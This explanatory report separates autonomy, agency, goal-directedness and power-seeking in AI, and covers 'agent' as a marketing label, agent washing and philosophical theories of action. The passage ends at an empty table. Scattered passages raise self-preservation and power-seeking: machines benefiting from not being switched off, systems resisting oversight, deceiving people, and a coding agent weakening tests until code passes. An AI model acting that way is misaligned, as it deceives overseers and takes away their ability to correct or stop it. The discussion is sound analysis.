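# Autonomy, agency, goal-directedness and power-seeking in the AI debate: four properties often treated as one

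## What do autonomy, agency, goal-directedness and power-seeking each mean?

Autonomy, agency, goal-directedness and power-seeking are four properties that people ascribe to artificial intelligence (AI) systems when discussing their behavior and the harm they might do. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving its steps. Agency, in philosophy, is the capacity to act, usually for reasons. A system is goal-directed if it steers toward an outcome, and power-seeking if it gathers resources or influence because they help with something else. Writers on AI often use the word "agent" to cover all four properties, although a system can have a great deal of one and almost none of another.

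### From language model to language-model agent

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. They start with a neural network, a set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. They run huge quantities of text through it, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's predictions gradually improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text and contains a great deal of information. It runs only when someone supplies a prompt, and it stops once it has returned a continuation.

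Reinforcement learning trains a system through the consequences of its actions. The learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the learner so that behaviour with a high total reward becomes more likely. Because the total counts and not only the next reward, a game-playing program can learn moves that gain nothing at once but help later, such as giving up a chess piece for a better position. Developers use the same method on language models after pre-training. The reward sometimes comes from human judgments of the model's answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

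A language-model agent is a large language model (LLM) that calls software tools in a loop until a task is done or something stops it. The software developer Simon Willison, who collected 211 definitions of "agent" from his Twitter followers, settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a login test fails and fix it. The surrounding software, called the harness or scaffolding, passes the request to the model with a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model returns text in a set format that requests one of these tools, for example to read the test file. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the running text and calls the model again on the longer text. The model then requests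 an edit, and after that a new run of the test. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no further request, when the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost, or when the programmer interrupts.

Willison insists on a stopping condition because a loop that pursues a goal has to end. He also notes that the earlier steps stay in the running text and serve as short-term memory. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because in some products one model sets the goals of others.

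In this arrangement the model only returns text, and the harness acts on it. Tarsney (2025) says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that present-day language models are not particularly agentic by themselves, but that a larger system built around one can behave agentically. Whoever builds or runs the harness chooses which tools it offers, when it stops and whether it waits for a person's approval, so two products with identical weights can differ greatly in what they do unasked.

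### Four working definitions

The definitions that follow are working ones, and later sections test them.

*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval while it runs. A robot vacuum cleaner that does the floors while its owner is at work has much more autonomy than a hand-held one, which has none. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it similarly, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that a developer can choose this level separately from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before each action has little autonomy. Their "user" may be another AI system, whereas the definition here concerns only human direction, so a program that takes all its orders from another program, with no person involved, counts here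 as highly autonomous.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung reserves high autonomy for beings that, like cats, learn about the world and rely less on what evolution or a designer built into them. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it concerns independence from the designer. Someone deciding whether to leave a system running overnight needs to know whether anyone will be there when it acts, and a system that has learned nothing can act alone for years.

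In philosophy, *agency* is the capacity to act, usually for reasons. A woman acts when she raises her arm to hail a taxi, but not when her leg jerks because a doctor has tapped her knee. Philosophers of action disagree about what it takes to have a reason, including whether it requires beliefs and desires.

Computer scientists have long used a much thinner notion of agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from the field, beginning with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which counts as an agent anything we can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A thermostat meets this definition, though it does not act for reasons. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of agents in software engineering, warns that agency "means something rather different in philosophy and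 ethics" than in discussions of agentic AI. This report therefore uses "philosophical agency" for the capacity to act for reasons, "agent in the thin sense" for anything that meets Russell and Norvig's definition, and "language-model agent" for a language model that uses tools in a loop.

*Goal-directedness* is how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it steers toward some outcome. Suppose a commuter finds her usual road closed, takes another, finds that one closed too, and parks and walks. The assumption that she is heading for the office predicts this far better than a list of her usual turns. Dung gives a similar minimal definition, in which a system has a goal when ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour, and no deeper mental state is necessary. By that test a chess engine has goals, but a pocket calculator does not, because it has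 no state that it keeps returning to when disturbed.

The test leaves some cases unclear. Dung also writes that we best predict sufficiently complex language models by ascribing to them the goal of predicting text accurately, but it is not obvious why this should count as a goal if producing accurate sums does not count as one for a calculator. Researchers have proposed formal measures partly to settle such cases.

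*Power-seeking* is acquiring or keeping resources, influence, options or freedom from control because they help with other goals. A student who saves money before she knows what she will spend it on does this in a mild and blameless way. Someone who unexpectedly inherits a fortune gains power without seeking it. The worry about AI rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. For example, a machine that fetches coffee and a machine that makes paperclips are both more likely to achieve their goals if nobody switches them off. Philosophers dispute how far the thesis extends to power in general, and Tarsney defends only a qualified form of it. Power-seeking presupposes some goal that the power would serve, so it is connected to goal-directedness by definition.

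A separate word, *reach*, is useful for what a system can change in the world through its tools, permissions and connections, because discussions of agency are often about reach. Feng and colleagues, for instance, define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They then compare an agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, with an agent that has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback. They give the first low agency and high autonomy, and the second higher agency and lower autonomy. The two agents' ratings for agency differ because of their tools, and the example doesn't show whether either agent has intentions.

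### Six systems that separate the properties

The entries below are rough judgments under the working definitions. No one has measured them.

| System | Autonomy | Philosophical agency | Goal-directedness | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled backup script | High | None | Little | None |
| Chess engine | High during a game | None, on most theories | High | Only on the board |
| Protein-structure predictor | Little | None | Little | None |
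| Employee under close supervision | Little | Full | High | Varies from person to person |
| Self-copying computer worm | High | None | Little | Gathers machines without planning |
| Coding agent | Low to high, depending on settings | Disputed | Considerable within a task | A question for tests |

A script that copies a folder to a second disk at two every morning may run for years with nobody watching. If the second disk fills up, the script fails rather than clearing space or looking for another disk. We can predict all of this better from its few lines of code than by supposing it has an aim.

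A chess engine is the opposite case. Its moves change in response to the opponent's but still lead toward checkmate. Along the way it captures pieces and limits the opponent's options, which looks like power-seeking on a small scale, but it has no influence beyond the board.

AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, has little, if any, of the four properties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among predictors of molecular structure and lists Claude Code, a coding product from Anthropic, among AI agents. A researcher gives AlphaFold 3 a description of some molecules, and it returns a predicted arrangement in space and stops. It could be said to aim at accuracy only in the sense that a pocket calculator does.

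When a supervisor checks every prescription a trainee pharmacist fills before it leaves the counter, the trainee loses most of her autonomy but none of her agency. She still weighs reasons and could refuse to fill an order. An approval step in an AI product therefore shows who makes the final decision, but it is no evidence about whether the system has agency in the philosopher's sense.

A computer worm scans a network for machines with a particular flaw and copies itself onto each one it finds, and every copy then does the same. If each copy infects one new machine an hour and there are enough vulnerable machines, a single infected machine becomes more than a million after twenty hours. This is a large gain in computing resources, but on the strict definition the worm is not seeking power, because nothing in the program treats the machines as a means to a further end, though its author may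 have one in mind.

The coding agent is the difficult row, and most current arguments are about it. It waits before every command when approval is switched on, but the same model in the same harness may work alone for hours when approval is switched off. Within a task it behaves much like the commuter, because when a test fails it edits the code again instead of stopping.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings also show that the properties can vary independently. On scales from 0 to 5, they give the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated with tools attached, the same 3 for autonomy. For efficacy, their term for the power to affect an environment, AlphaGo gets 1 and Claude gets 3. These are two scholars' judgments about systems that are now old, but even for this pair they give no single answer to "how agentic is it?"

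### The two inferences

Many definitions combine properties that the table separates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan toward goals, adapt as it carries out tasks of several steps and interact with its environment, all "with little to no human oversight". This wording leaves it unclear whether a coding agent that waits for approval of each command still qualifies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, also includes "a degree of autonomy" in its definition of AI agents. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision, so a single AI agent generally does not count as agentic AI.

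Researchers sometimes deliberately use these terms loosely. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on how people assign causes when AI is involved, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of its definition of an agent that its scenarios vary. This is harmless within the experiments, but a reader who quotes one of the results as being about "agency" will be quoting a result about autonomy, meaning freedom from outside control and the setting of one's own goals.

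Two common inferences about risk, "it is agentic, so it is dangerous" and "it is not an agent, so it is safe", depend on treating these properties as one.

In the argument "it is agentic, so it is dangerous", "agentic" is the industry's label for a product that carries out multi-step tasks. The conclusion follows only if the word means a system that pursues its own aims and gathers power to achieve them. In "it is not an agent, so it is safe", "agent" refers to the system alone, but the conclusion follows only if no agent is involved at all, including any person or program that acts on the system's output.

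Few people who have thought about the matter draw either inference without further steps. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio comes nearest to stating both, in a talk that opened by calling agents "a hot thing" and promising to explain "why it's dangerous". But Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, adds intermediate steps, including self-preserving behaviour, deception and the loss of human control, and proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer path and as a monitor for agents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) disagrees with him less than it seems to. It holds that agency "isn't inherently risky" and that danger comes when goal-directed behaviour combines with other capabilities. But it defines agency as observable goal-directed behaviour, such as a chess program's steady progress toward checkmate, and it too expects that goal-directed systems could act to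 preserve themselves and resist oversight.

Dung thinks that low autonomy and low efficacy, his term for acting on the world without someone else's help, make it harder for an AI system to take power by itself. But he argues that people could still use such a system to suppress or kill others, and that the system could still do massive harm by deceiving the people it deals with.

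## How did "agent" become a product label?

The software industry took the word "agent" from an older debate in computing that nobody had settled. Willison's *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* quotes a 1984 interview in which Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, predicted that computers would turn from tools into "agents", as if a little person inside the box had started to anticipate what the user wanted. Jobs expected this to mature by the early 1990s. In 1994 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reported a colleague's remark that researchers found the question "what is an agent?" embarrassing. Wooldridge thought the disagreement might do little harm while people were building useful things, but warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term.

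### From AutoGPT to a billion agents

In spring 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, an open-source program that took a goal from its user and then called OpenAI's language model GPT-4 repeatedly, asking for the next step each time and carrying it out. Imitators such as BabyAGI and AgentGPT followed within weeks. These programs often got stuck repeating the same steps, but they put a language model in a loop with tools, as most later agent products do. They probably also did much to spread the idea of an agent as something you give a goal and leave alone.

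That December, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI tried to give the word a more careful meaning. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes "agenticness" as having four components: the difficulty and variety of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can achieve them in, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without direct supervision. Their example was an assistant that, when asked for help baking a chocolate cake, works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. They saw no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4, so they treated agenticness as a matter of degree. They distinguished it from consciousness and self-motivation, and assumed that people would generally set the goals.

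The adjective caught on in 2024, mostly without these qualifications. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop that year that "agent" had no consensus definition, although startups and large companies were already announcing plans to sell agents as personal assistants, virtual employees and software engineers.

The most ambitious of these plans came from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations. In September 2024, Salesforce (2024) announced Agentforce, a set of products that it said could plan and carry out tasks "without requiring human intervention". Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, wanted "one billion agents" in use by the end of 2025. Fortune (2024) described this as a change of strategy, since Salesforce had until then concentrated on assistants that wait for a user's prompt. Salesforce dismissed such "copilots" as outdated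 in the announcement, yet its list of new agents included "Agentforce (formerly Einstein Copilot)". It said it had upgraded the old assistant to retrieve data, make a plan and act on it. If so, the product had changed, but customers could not have known that from the new name alone.

The figures that circulated in 2026 do not show whether Benioff got his billion agents, because they measure other things. The Next Web's *29,000 Agentforce deals and a 30 per cent stock decline* counts deals, and one deal may cover a single agent or thousands. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* gives revenue of about $1.2 billion a year and adds that Salesforce's partners were not seeing a similar surge. Salesforce's own *Agentic Enterprise Index* reports 734 million "AWUs", the company's unit of agent output, as of April 2026. It isn't clear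 that a count of agents would tell us much more. In a May 2026 remark included in Willison's collection, Boris Mann says that "11 AI agents" means about as much as "11 spreadsheets".

### What the companies mean by it

In December 2024 Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic distinguished workflows from agents, a distinction many builders still find useful. In a *workflow*, as they use the term, a programmer sets the steps in advance and language models carry them out, while in an *agent* the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". For example, a workflow for a shop's refund requests always looks up the order, checks the date and drafts a reply, in that sequence. An agent with the same tools might skip the date, notice that the parcel never arrived and look up the courier's records instead.

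The distinction is about who chooses the steps, regardless of how closely anyone supervises them. The refund workflow could run all night unsupervised, whereas Schluntz and Zhang expected agents to pause at checkpoints for human feedback. They advised developers to find the simplest solution that works, even if that meant not building an agentic system.

OpenAI's public definitions instead emphasised independence. When the company launched Operator, which controls a web browser, in January 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman defined agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". Willison noted that Operator frequently prompted users to confirm before it continued, and that OpenAI's staff took over during the demonstration to enter credit card details. In October 2025 he recorded a nearly identical definition from an OpenAI press pack, that an agent is a system that can "work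 independently on behalf of the user". Meanwhile OpenAI was selling a browser tool called "ChatGPT agent" and an Agents SDK, a kit for developers to build systems that run tools in a loop.

The table compares several of these statements, using the working definitions from the previous section. Salesforce was describing a product rather than defining a term. The statements from Anthropic, Altman and Mistral, a French developer of language models, are as Willison quotes them.

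| Who and when | What an agent does | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Philosophical agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023 | Achieves complex goals, adapting, with little supervision | Yes, by degree | Yes | No; they separate it from self-motivation |
| Salesforce, September 2024 | Analyses data, decides, plans and acts | Yes | Yes | Hinted at in talk of reasoning and decisions |
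| Schluntz and Zhang, Anthropic, December 2024 | Directs its own steps and tool use | Yes, with pauses | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | Does work for you independently | Yes | Implied by "a task" | Not mentioned |
| Hannah Moran, Anthropic, May 2025 | Uses tools in a loop | Not mentioned | Barely | Not mentioned |
| Mistral, May 2025 | Plans, uses tools and acts towards specific goals | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
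| Willison, September 2025 | Runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal | Not mentioned | Yes | Denied |

None of these definitions mentions power-seeking, so the table has no column for it. "Goal" here means a task that someone assigns, and the companies don't claim that their products want anything.

Altman's and Moran's definitions have almost nothing in common. Altman's requires independence, Moran's requires tools, and neither includes the other's requirement. A coding agent that asks permission before every command meets Moran's definition but hardly meets Altman's. The backup script from the previous section would meet Altman's if someone were willing to call it AI.

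Google sometimes avoids the problem by adding a qualifier. In August 2025 it called its product Jules an "asynchronous coding agent", meaning one that works on code in the background. Willison, who was then still avoiding the word "agent" on its own, found this label specific enough to be useful.

A month later Willison stopped resisting the term and announced that its meaning had settled. A language model had sorted the definitions in his collection into 13 groups, but he had noticed that he could now say "agent" to other developers without defining it or putting it in scare quotes. This was mainly because many suppliers of language models had built the same loop of model and tools into their interfaces, so when a developer said she was building an agent, he could assume she meant that loop.

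This is one well-placed observer's impression from his own conversations, and he limited it to people who build with language models. He still found business people using "agent" to mean a replacement for staff, an idea he called science fiction, partly because a program cannot take responsibility for what it does.

The limits of the agreement showed within weeks. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview that agents would take about a decade to work. Willison had just accepted 2025 as "the year of agents". Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern that learns on the job. Willison agreed that this would not arrive in 2025, but answered that coding agents running tools in a loop were already here.

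### Agent washing

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) accused many vendors of "agent washing", meaning that they gave existing chatbots, assistants and automation software the new name without adding substantial new abilities. It estimated that "only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real". The number was widely repeated, but ITPro's *‘Agent washing’ is here* reported it as 130 real products, which is a different quantity because one vendor may sell many.

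Gartner called the figure an estimate and published it without listing the 130 vendors or explaining how it had counted them, though it referred clients to a further report. The lack of a stated test matters because Gartner's own analysts use different standards. *Everyone's talking about AI agents. Barely anyone knows what they are*, a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Bousquette, reports that Gartner's Tom Coshow asks whether the AI makes a decision and whether it takes action. A chatbot that Capital One built for car dealers passes, because a language model decides what to show the customer and the bot can book a test drive. In the June announcement, by contrast, Gartner's Anushree Verma said that current models lacked the maturity and agency to achieve complex business goals autonomously. A great many vendors might pass Coshow's test, but it is hard to see how even 130 could have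 met Verma's standard.

In June, Gartner predicted that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028. In August, it predicted that 40% would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. Either Gartner had become much more optimistic in two months, or it does not count every task-specific agent as agentic AI.

Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing software, and customers who fear being fooled have a reason to buy it, though this doesn't prove the complaint wrong. In the same *Wall Street Journal* article, Robert Blumofe, chief technology officer of the internet company Akamai, said that many of the agents he saw needed a user's direction before acting, and wondered whether "assistive agent" was a contradiction in terms.

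Gartner's next warning covered only supply chain planning software. In May 2026 Gartner (2026) told users of this software that vendors were relabelling conventional automation as agentic. It said that most current "agentic" features in this field helped people ask questions and read recommendations, but did little to change how decisions were made. It defined full autonomy as software generating plans, picking the best one and carrying it out with no human involved, and it thought that vendors who promised this before 2027 were exaggerating. It gave no new count of vendors.

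### A count with published criteria

Researchers at several universities have compiled an index of AI agents. The first edition covered 67 systems, with data from August 2024 to January 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. The second, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, appeared in February 2026 and describes the market as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used language models to search for systems, found 95 candidates and included 30.

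To be included, a product had to meet four conditions for agency. It had to do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and adapt to new or vaguely worded tasks. It also had to be prominent by some measure, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion, and be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suited to general use.

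A candidate could therefore be excluded for being small or specialised, so the 65 exclusions do not measure agent washing. The fall from 67 to 30 likewise reflects stricter rules, not a shrinking market. The index cannot confirm or refute Gartner's 130. The count depends heavily on the criteria. Staufer and colleagues mention a public directory of more than 600 systems and products presented as agentic, more than twenty times the number they admitted.

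The 30 products still differ widely in autonomy. The researchers graded them on the five-level scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which runs from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes. Ordinary chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents were at level 4 or 5, where the user may have little chance to step in before the task is over. Business platforms had different levels for designing an agent and running it. An employee designs the agent with the software's help at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent may then run at levels 3 to 5, starting by itself when an email arrives, for example.

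These grades rest on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with companies, only four of which gave substantive comments. The researchers did not test how the products behave. In a footnote, they say they use "agentic", "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing human-like intentions or agency to the systems.

### The label in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, "agent" was a common label in software marketing, and at least one analyst firm was checking whether products deserved it. In September, Constellation Research's *Agentic AI Washing* (2026) rated Oracle's databases against an "Agentic AI-Washing Checklist". In November, Lane (2026) complained in *Talking The AI Talk Without Walking The AI Walk* that every software company's homepage he loaded told him about AI, "agentic this, copilot that". The same month, Rijo (2026) reported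 in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* that marketers were getting conflicting definitions from their suppliers. The marketing software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off in its definition of an agent, while Amazon's guide does not.

Advertising agencies' descriptions of their AI platforms can reveal little about what the platforms do. In June the consultancy 3C Ventures examined the platforms that many of the large agency groups promote. It found that, with the branding removed, "it would be nearly impossible" to match a description to its agency, according to Digiday's *Agency AI pitches are starting to face harder questions*, but that the platforms' abilities varied "dramatically". It also found that clients often could not tell where the automation stopped and the agency's staff took over.

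A buyer who reads "agentic" on a product page can reasonably guess that the product uses a language model that can operate other software, though she can't be sure, because so much conventional automation is now called agentic too. She also can't tell from the word how much the product does before someone approves it, or whether it does the job well. In a survey that Gartner published in October 2025, 45% of marketing technology leaders who were piloting or using agents said that vendors' agents fell short of the business performance they had expected. Those products may still have been agents by anyone's definition.

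She will learn more by asking specific questions. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew in *How to define an AI agent* that he asks what an agent has access to and how its makers built it. The index gives her reason to ask also which actions need a person's approval and how the agent can be stopped. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 products, even though those four run autonomously. In the business platform HubSpot, agents need a person's approval for their actions by default, but the customer can change this during setup, and agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

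## Are AI agents agents in the philosopher's sense?

Staufer and colleagues left open whether any of the 30 products in their index has philosophical agency. Many computer scientists assume that artificial systems are agents. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, observes that Russell and Norvig start from this premise in their textbook and never defend it. He finds this odd, since AI researchers are much more careful about claiming that machines understand anything.

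Philosophers of action have mostly asked when behaviour is something a person does and when it merely happens to her. Wong points out that they assume she can act at all, which is reasonable for healthy adults. For a machine, he argues, we first have to settle whether it can act.

### What the thin definitions let in

Russell and Norvig's definition admits even a thermostat, whose thermometer does the perceiving and whose switch does the acting.

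In 1995 Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a more demanding definition, in which an agent runs without direct human intervention, responds to changes around it, communicates with people or other agents, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, list the same four properties among those that definitions in AI often share. A thermostat runs on its own and responds to the temperature, but it doesn't take the initiative or communicate with people or other agents. A coding agent has all four properties, at least when it doesn't have to wait for approval.

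The following year Stan Franklin and Art Graesser dropped the requirement that an agent communicate, but said that it acts over time in pursuit of "its own agenda". A thermostat keeps a room at 19 degrees because somebody set the dial. It meets this condition if a system's own agenda is whatever the system works towards, but not if the agenda has to originate with the system. On the second reading, a coding agent working through a programmer's list probably doesn't meet it either.

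Gardner and Baulin complain that broad formal definitions may count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents. This does little harm in a textbook, where the definition serves mainly to describe many kinds of program in the same terms. But meeting such a definition is no evidence that a system acts for reasons.

### A coding agent and a failing test

In the earlier example, a programmer asked a coding agent to fix a failing login test. Suppose the test checks that a session lasts an hour, and it fails because one function uses local time and another uses universal time. The agent reads both functions and changes one line, and the test passes. It then reports that the session ended early because the functions used different time zones. Philosophers would disagree about whether the agent changed the line for a reason.

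In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe tied intentional action to the question "Why?". As Wong summarises her view, an action is intentional if the agent could say from her own point of view why she did it, whether or not she had rehearsed the answer. The coding agent always has an answer, but it might give one just as fluently if the programmer had changed the line herself and slipped the edit into the transcript. Anscombe thought that we know what we are doing intentionally without having to watch ourselves do it. To meet this standard, the agent would need an explanation that comes from whatever produced the edit, not from reading the transcript as a stranger would.

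Donald Davidson held that a reason for acting is a belief paired with a desire, and that the pair causes the action. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the example of someone who takes coffee from the cupboard because she wants a cup and believes there is coffee there. To have such a reason for its edit, the coding agent would need an internal state that favours a passing test and another that represents the clash of time zones, and together they would have to cause the edit. If it would have made the same edit whatever the functions contained, because programmers often make that edit when a session test fails, the clash was not its reason. An experimenter could check by correcting the clash, leaving the error message unchanged and seeing whether the agent still changed the line.

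Even a clear result might not settle whether those states are beliefs. Some philosophers, following Daniel Dennett, say that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts what it does, whatever is inside it. Others think successful prediction is not enough. Wong recalls the once prevailing view that action requires reason and reason requires language, which ruled out animals. A language model meets the language condition more easily than any dog does, so language seems a poor guide to what can act.

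Harry Frankfurt asked what makes a desire a person's own. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. His test is for being a person, and wantons still act, so a coding agent could fail it and still be an agent. To pass, it would need competing tendencies, such as repairing the code and weakening the test until the code passes, and a preference about which one it should act on that affects what it does. An instruction never to edit the tests partly serves as that preference, but it comes from the developer.

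On Christine Korsgaard's view, as Dung presents it, agents must be able to represent their reasons as reasons. A coding agent that edits a function because a test fails would also have to consider whether the failure is a good reason to edit it, and sometimes conclude that it isn't, perhaps because the company has decided that sessions should last a day and the test is out of date. Coding agents can write paragraphs that weigh reasons in this way, but they would meet Korsgaard's condition only if that weighing determined what they did next.

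Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a much less intellectual account of agency in 2009. Their minimal agent, in a definition Popa quotes, is distinguishable from its environment, does something by itself in that environment, and does so according to a goal or norm. A bacterium swimming towards food qualifies, and its norm comes from its need for food to stay alive.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply similar conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They conclude that a language model is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and only partly qualifies as the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks.

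The harness lets a coding agent do more, but it has little effect on whether the system is an agent in this sense. The repair usually leaves the model's weights unchanged, and if the agent accidentally deletes its own harness, that is, on this view, bad only for the programmer. A program that had to earn the money for its own servers, and stopped permanently when the money ran out, would come closer to meeting the standard.

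### Butlin on learning what leads to what

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the most basic difference between agents and everything else. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action when thought governs it, and that this requires learning. For example, a bird that enjoys red pellets comes to peck at them because learning has linked pecking to a state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets. Butlin objects that an image classifier passes this test too. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learns to answer "panda" when it is in the state that correlates with pandas, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

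AlexNet's answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so AlexNet cannot learn to give an answer for the sake of what it leads to. Reinforcement learning can teach a system to do that. In Q-learning, one form of it, the learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

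R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a learner is repairing code and its estimate for opening the session file is 0.2. Opening the file earns nothing, so R is 0, but it lets the learner edit the faulty line, which has an estimate of 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, so the learner raises its estimate for opening the file. Credit for the final success gradually spreads back to earlier steps that earned nothing. Butlin proposes that something is an agent if it selects some of its outputs because of this general kind of learning, which responds to what those outputs lead to over a whole episode. The learning need not be Q-learning, and he also accepts a cruder method that credits each action with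 the total reward that followed it.

By this standard, a base language model is not an agent, because during pre-training its prediction of one word doesn't affect the text it receives next. A coding agent can qualify as one if developers have also trained its model on whole tasks, where its edits change the files it reads later and the reward depends on the tests passing. Butlin counts such a system as an agent even after its developers freeze the model and it can no longer learn.

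He accepts an awkward consequence of his view. If engineers record everything a reinforcement learner does and use supervised learning to train a second system to copy it exactly, the copy is not an agent, because its training did not respond to the consequences of its own outputs. He says that a perfect replica of a living adult that emerged by chance from a swamp would not immediately be an agent either. This may be right as an account of goals, but knowing which of the two AI systems is an agent would not help anyone predict their behaviour, so it would give no reason to monitor one more closely than the other.

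### Do model-based learners act for reasons?

Some reinforcement learners build a model of their environment, a record of which states tend to follow which actions. R-Max, an algorithm Butlin describes in the 2022 article, keeps one table of the predicted next state for each action in each state, and another of the predicted reward in each state. It works out the consequences of every available sequence of actions a fixed number of steps ahead, then takes the first action of the best sequence.

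According to Dung, Butlin argued in a 2023 article that model-based learners act for reasons. Given a learner's goal, the fact that an action leads to a valuable state counts in favour of that action. A model-based learner represents such facts and uses them to choose. It therefore acts on "facts which count in favour of" its actions, which in Butlin's view is acting for reasons.

Dung replies that this shows only goal-directed control. A system under goal-directed control represents how good the outcomes are and how its actions bring them about, and uses both to decide what to do. A system under habitual control has learned only that certain actions are good in certain situations. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals by teaching a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. A rat under goal-directed control presses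 less as soon as it has the chance, whereas a rat acting from habit keeps pressing for a while.

Butlin grants that philosophers have usually taken acting for reasons to require more than calculating with outcomes. Reaching for a cup involves calculations in the brain about possible movements, which the person can neither experience nor reflect on. Dung argues that if calculating with outcomes were enough, behaviour driven by these calculations might count as acting for reasons. He thinks reasons must belong to the agent.

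This objection is persuasive for R-Max, because it is hard to believe that two tables and some arithmetic give anything a reason of its own. But the comparison with the brain is less decisive than it looks. The calculations that guide a person's reach bypass the person's other thoughts, whereas R-Max's calculations are its whole way of choosing, so they bypass nothing. Someone on Butlin's side could say that R-Max's reasons belong to it in the only way available to something so simple. The two of them disagree about whether that way is good enough, and no further fact about R-Max will settle the disagreement.

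Dung himself proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. By beliefs he means states that carry information, stay separate from the system's wants, combine with one another and change with new evidence. He leaves open whether both conditions are necessary. He suggests that some present or near-future model-based learners might meet the conditions for belief. He also assumes that none of this requires conscious experience, which he admits is controversial.

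A system that developers call model-free may still have a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, reports that a learner given no model developed an internal planning procedure by itself. The procedure resembled bidirectional search, which works forward from the present situation and backward from the goal at the same time. So knowing how developers trained a coding agent tells us only part of what it does before it edits code, and researchers have to look inside it to learn the rest.

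### Dung's five dimensions

Dung doesn't think a single property can serve every purpose people use "agency" for. He describes agency along five dimensions, and a system can be high on some and low on others. The last column of the table is a rough judgment about the coding agent in the example and is not Dung's.

| Dimension | What a high level involves | Minimal examples he gives | Coding agent fixing the test |
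|---|---|---|---|
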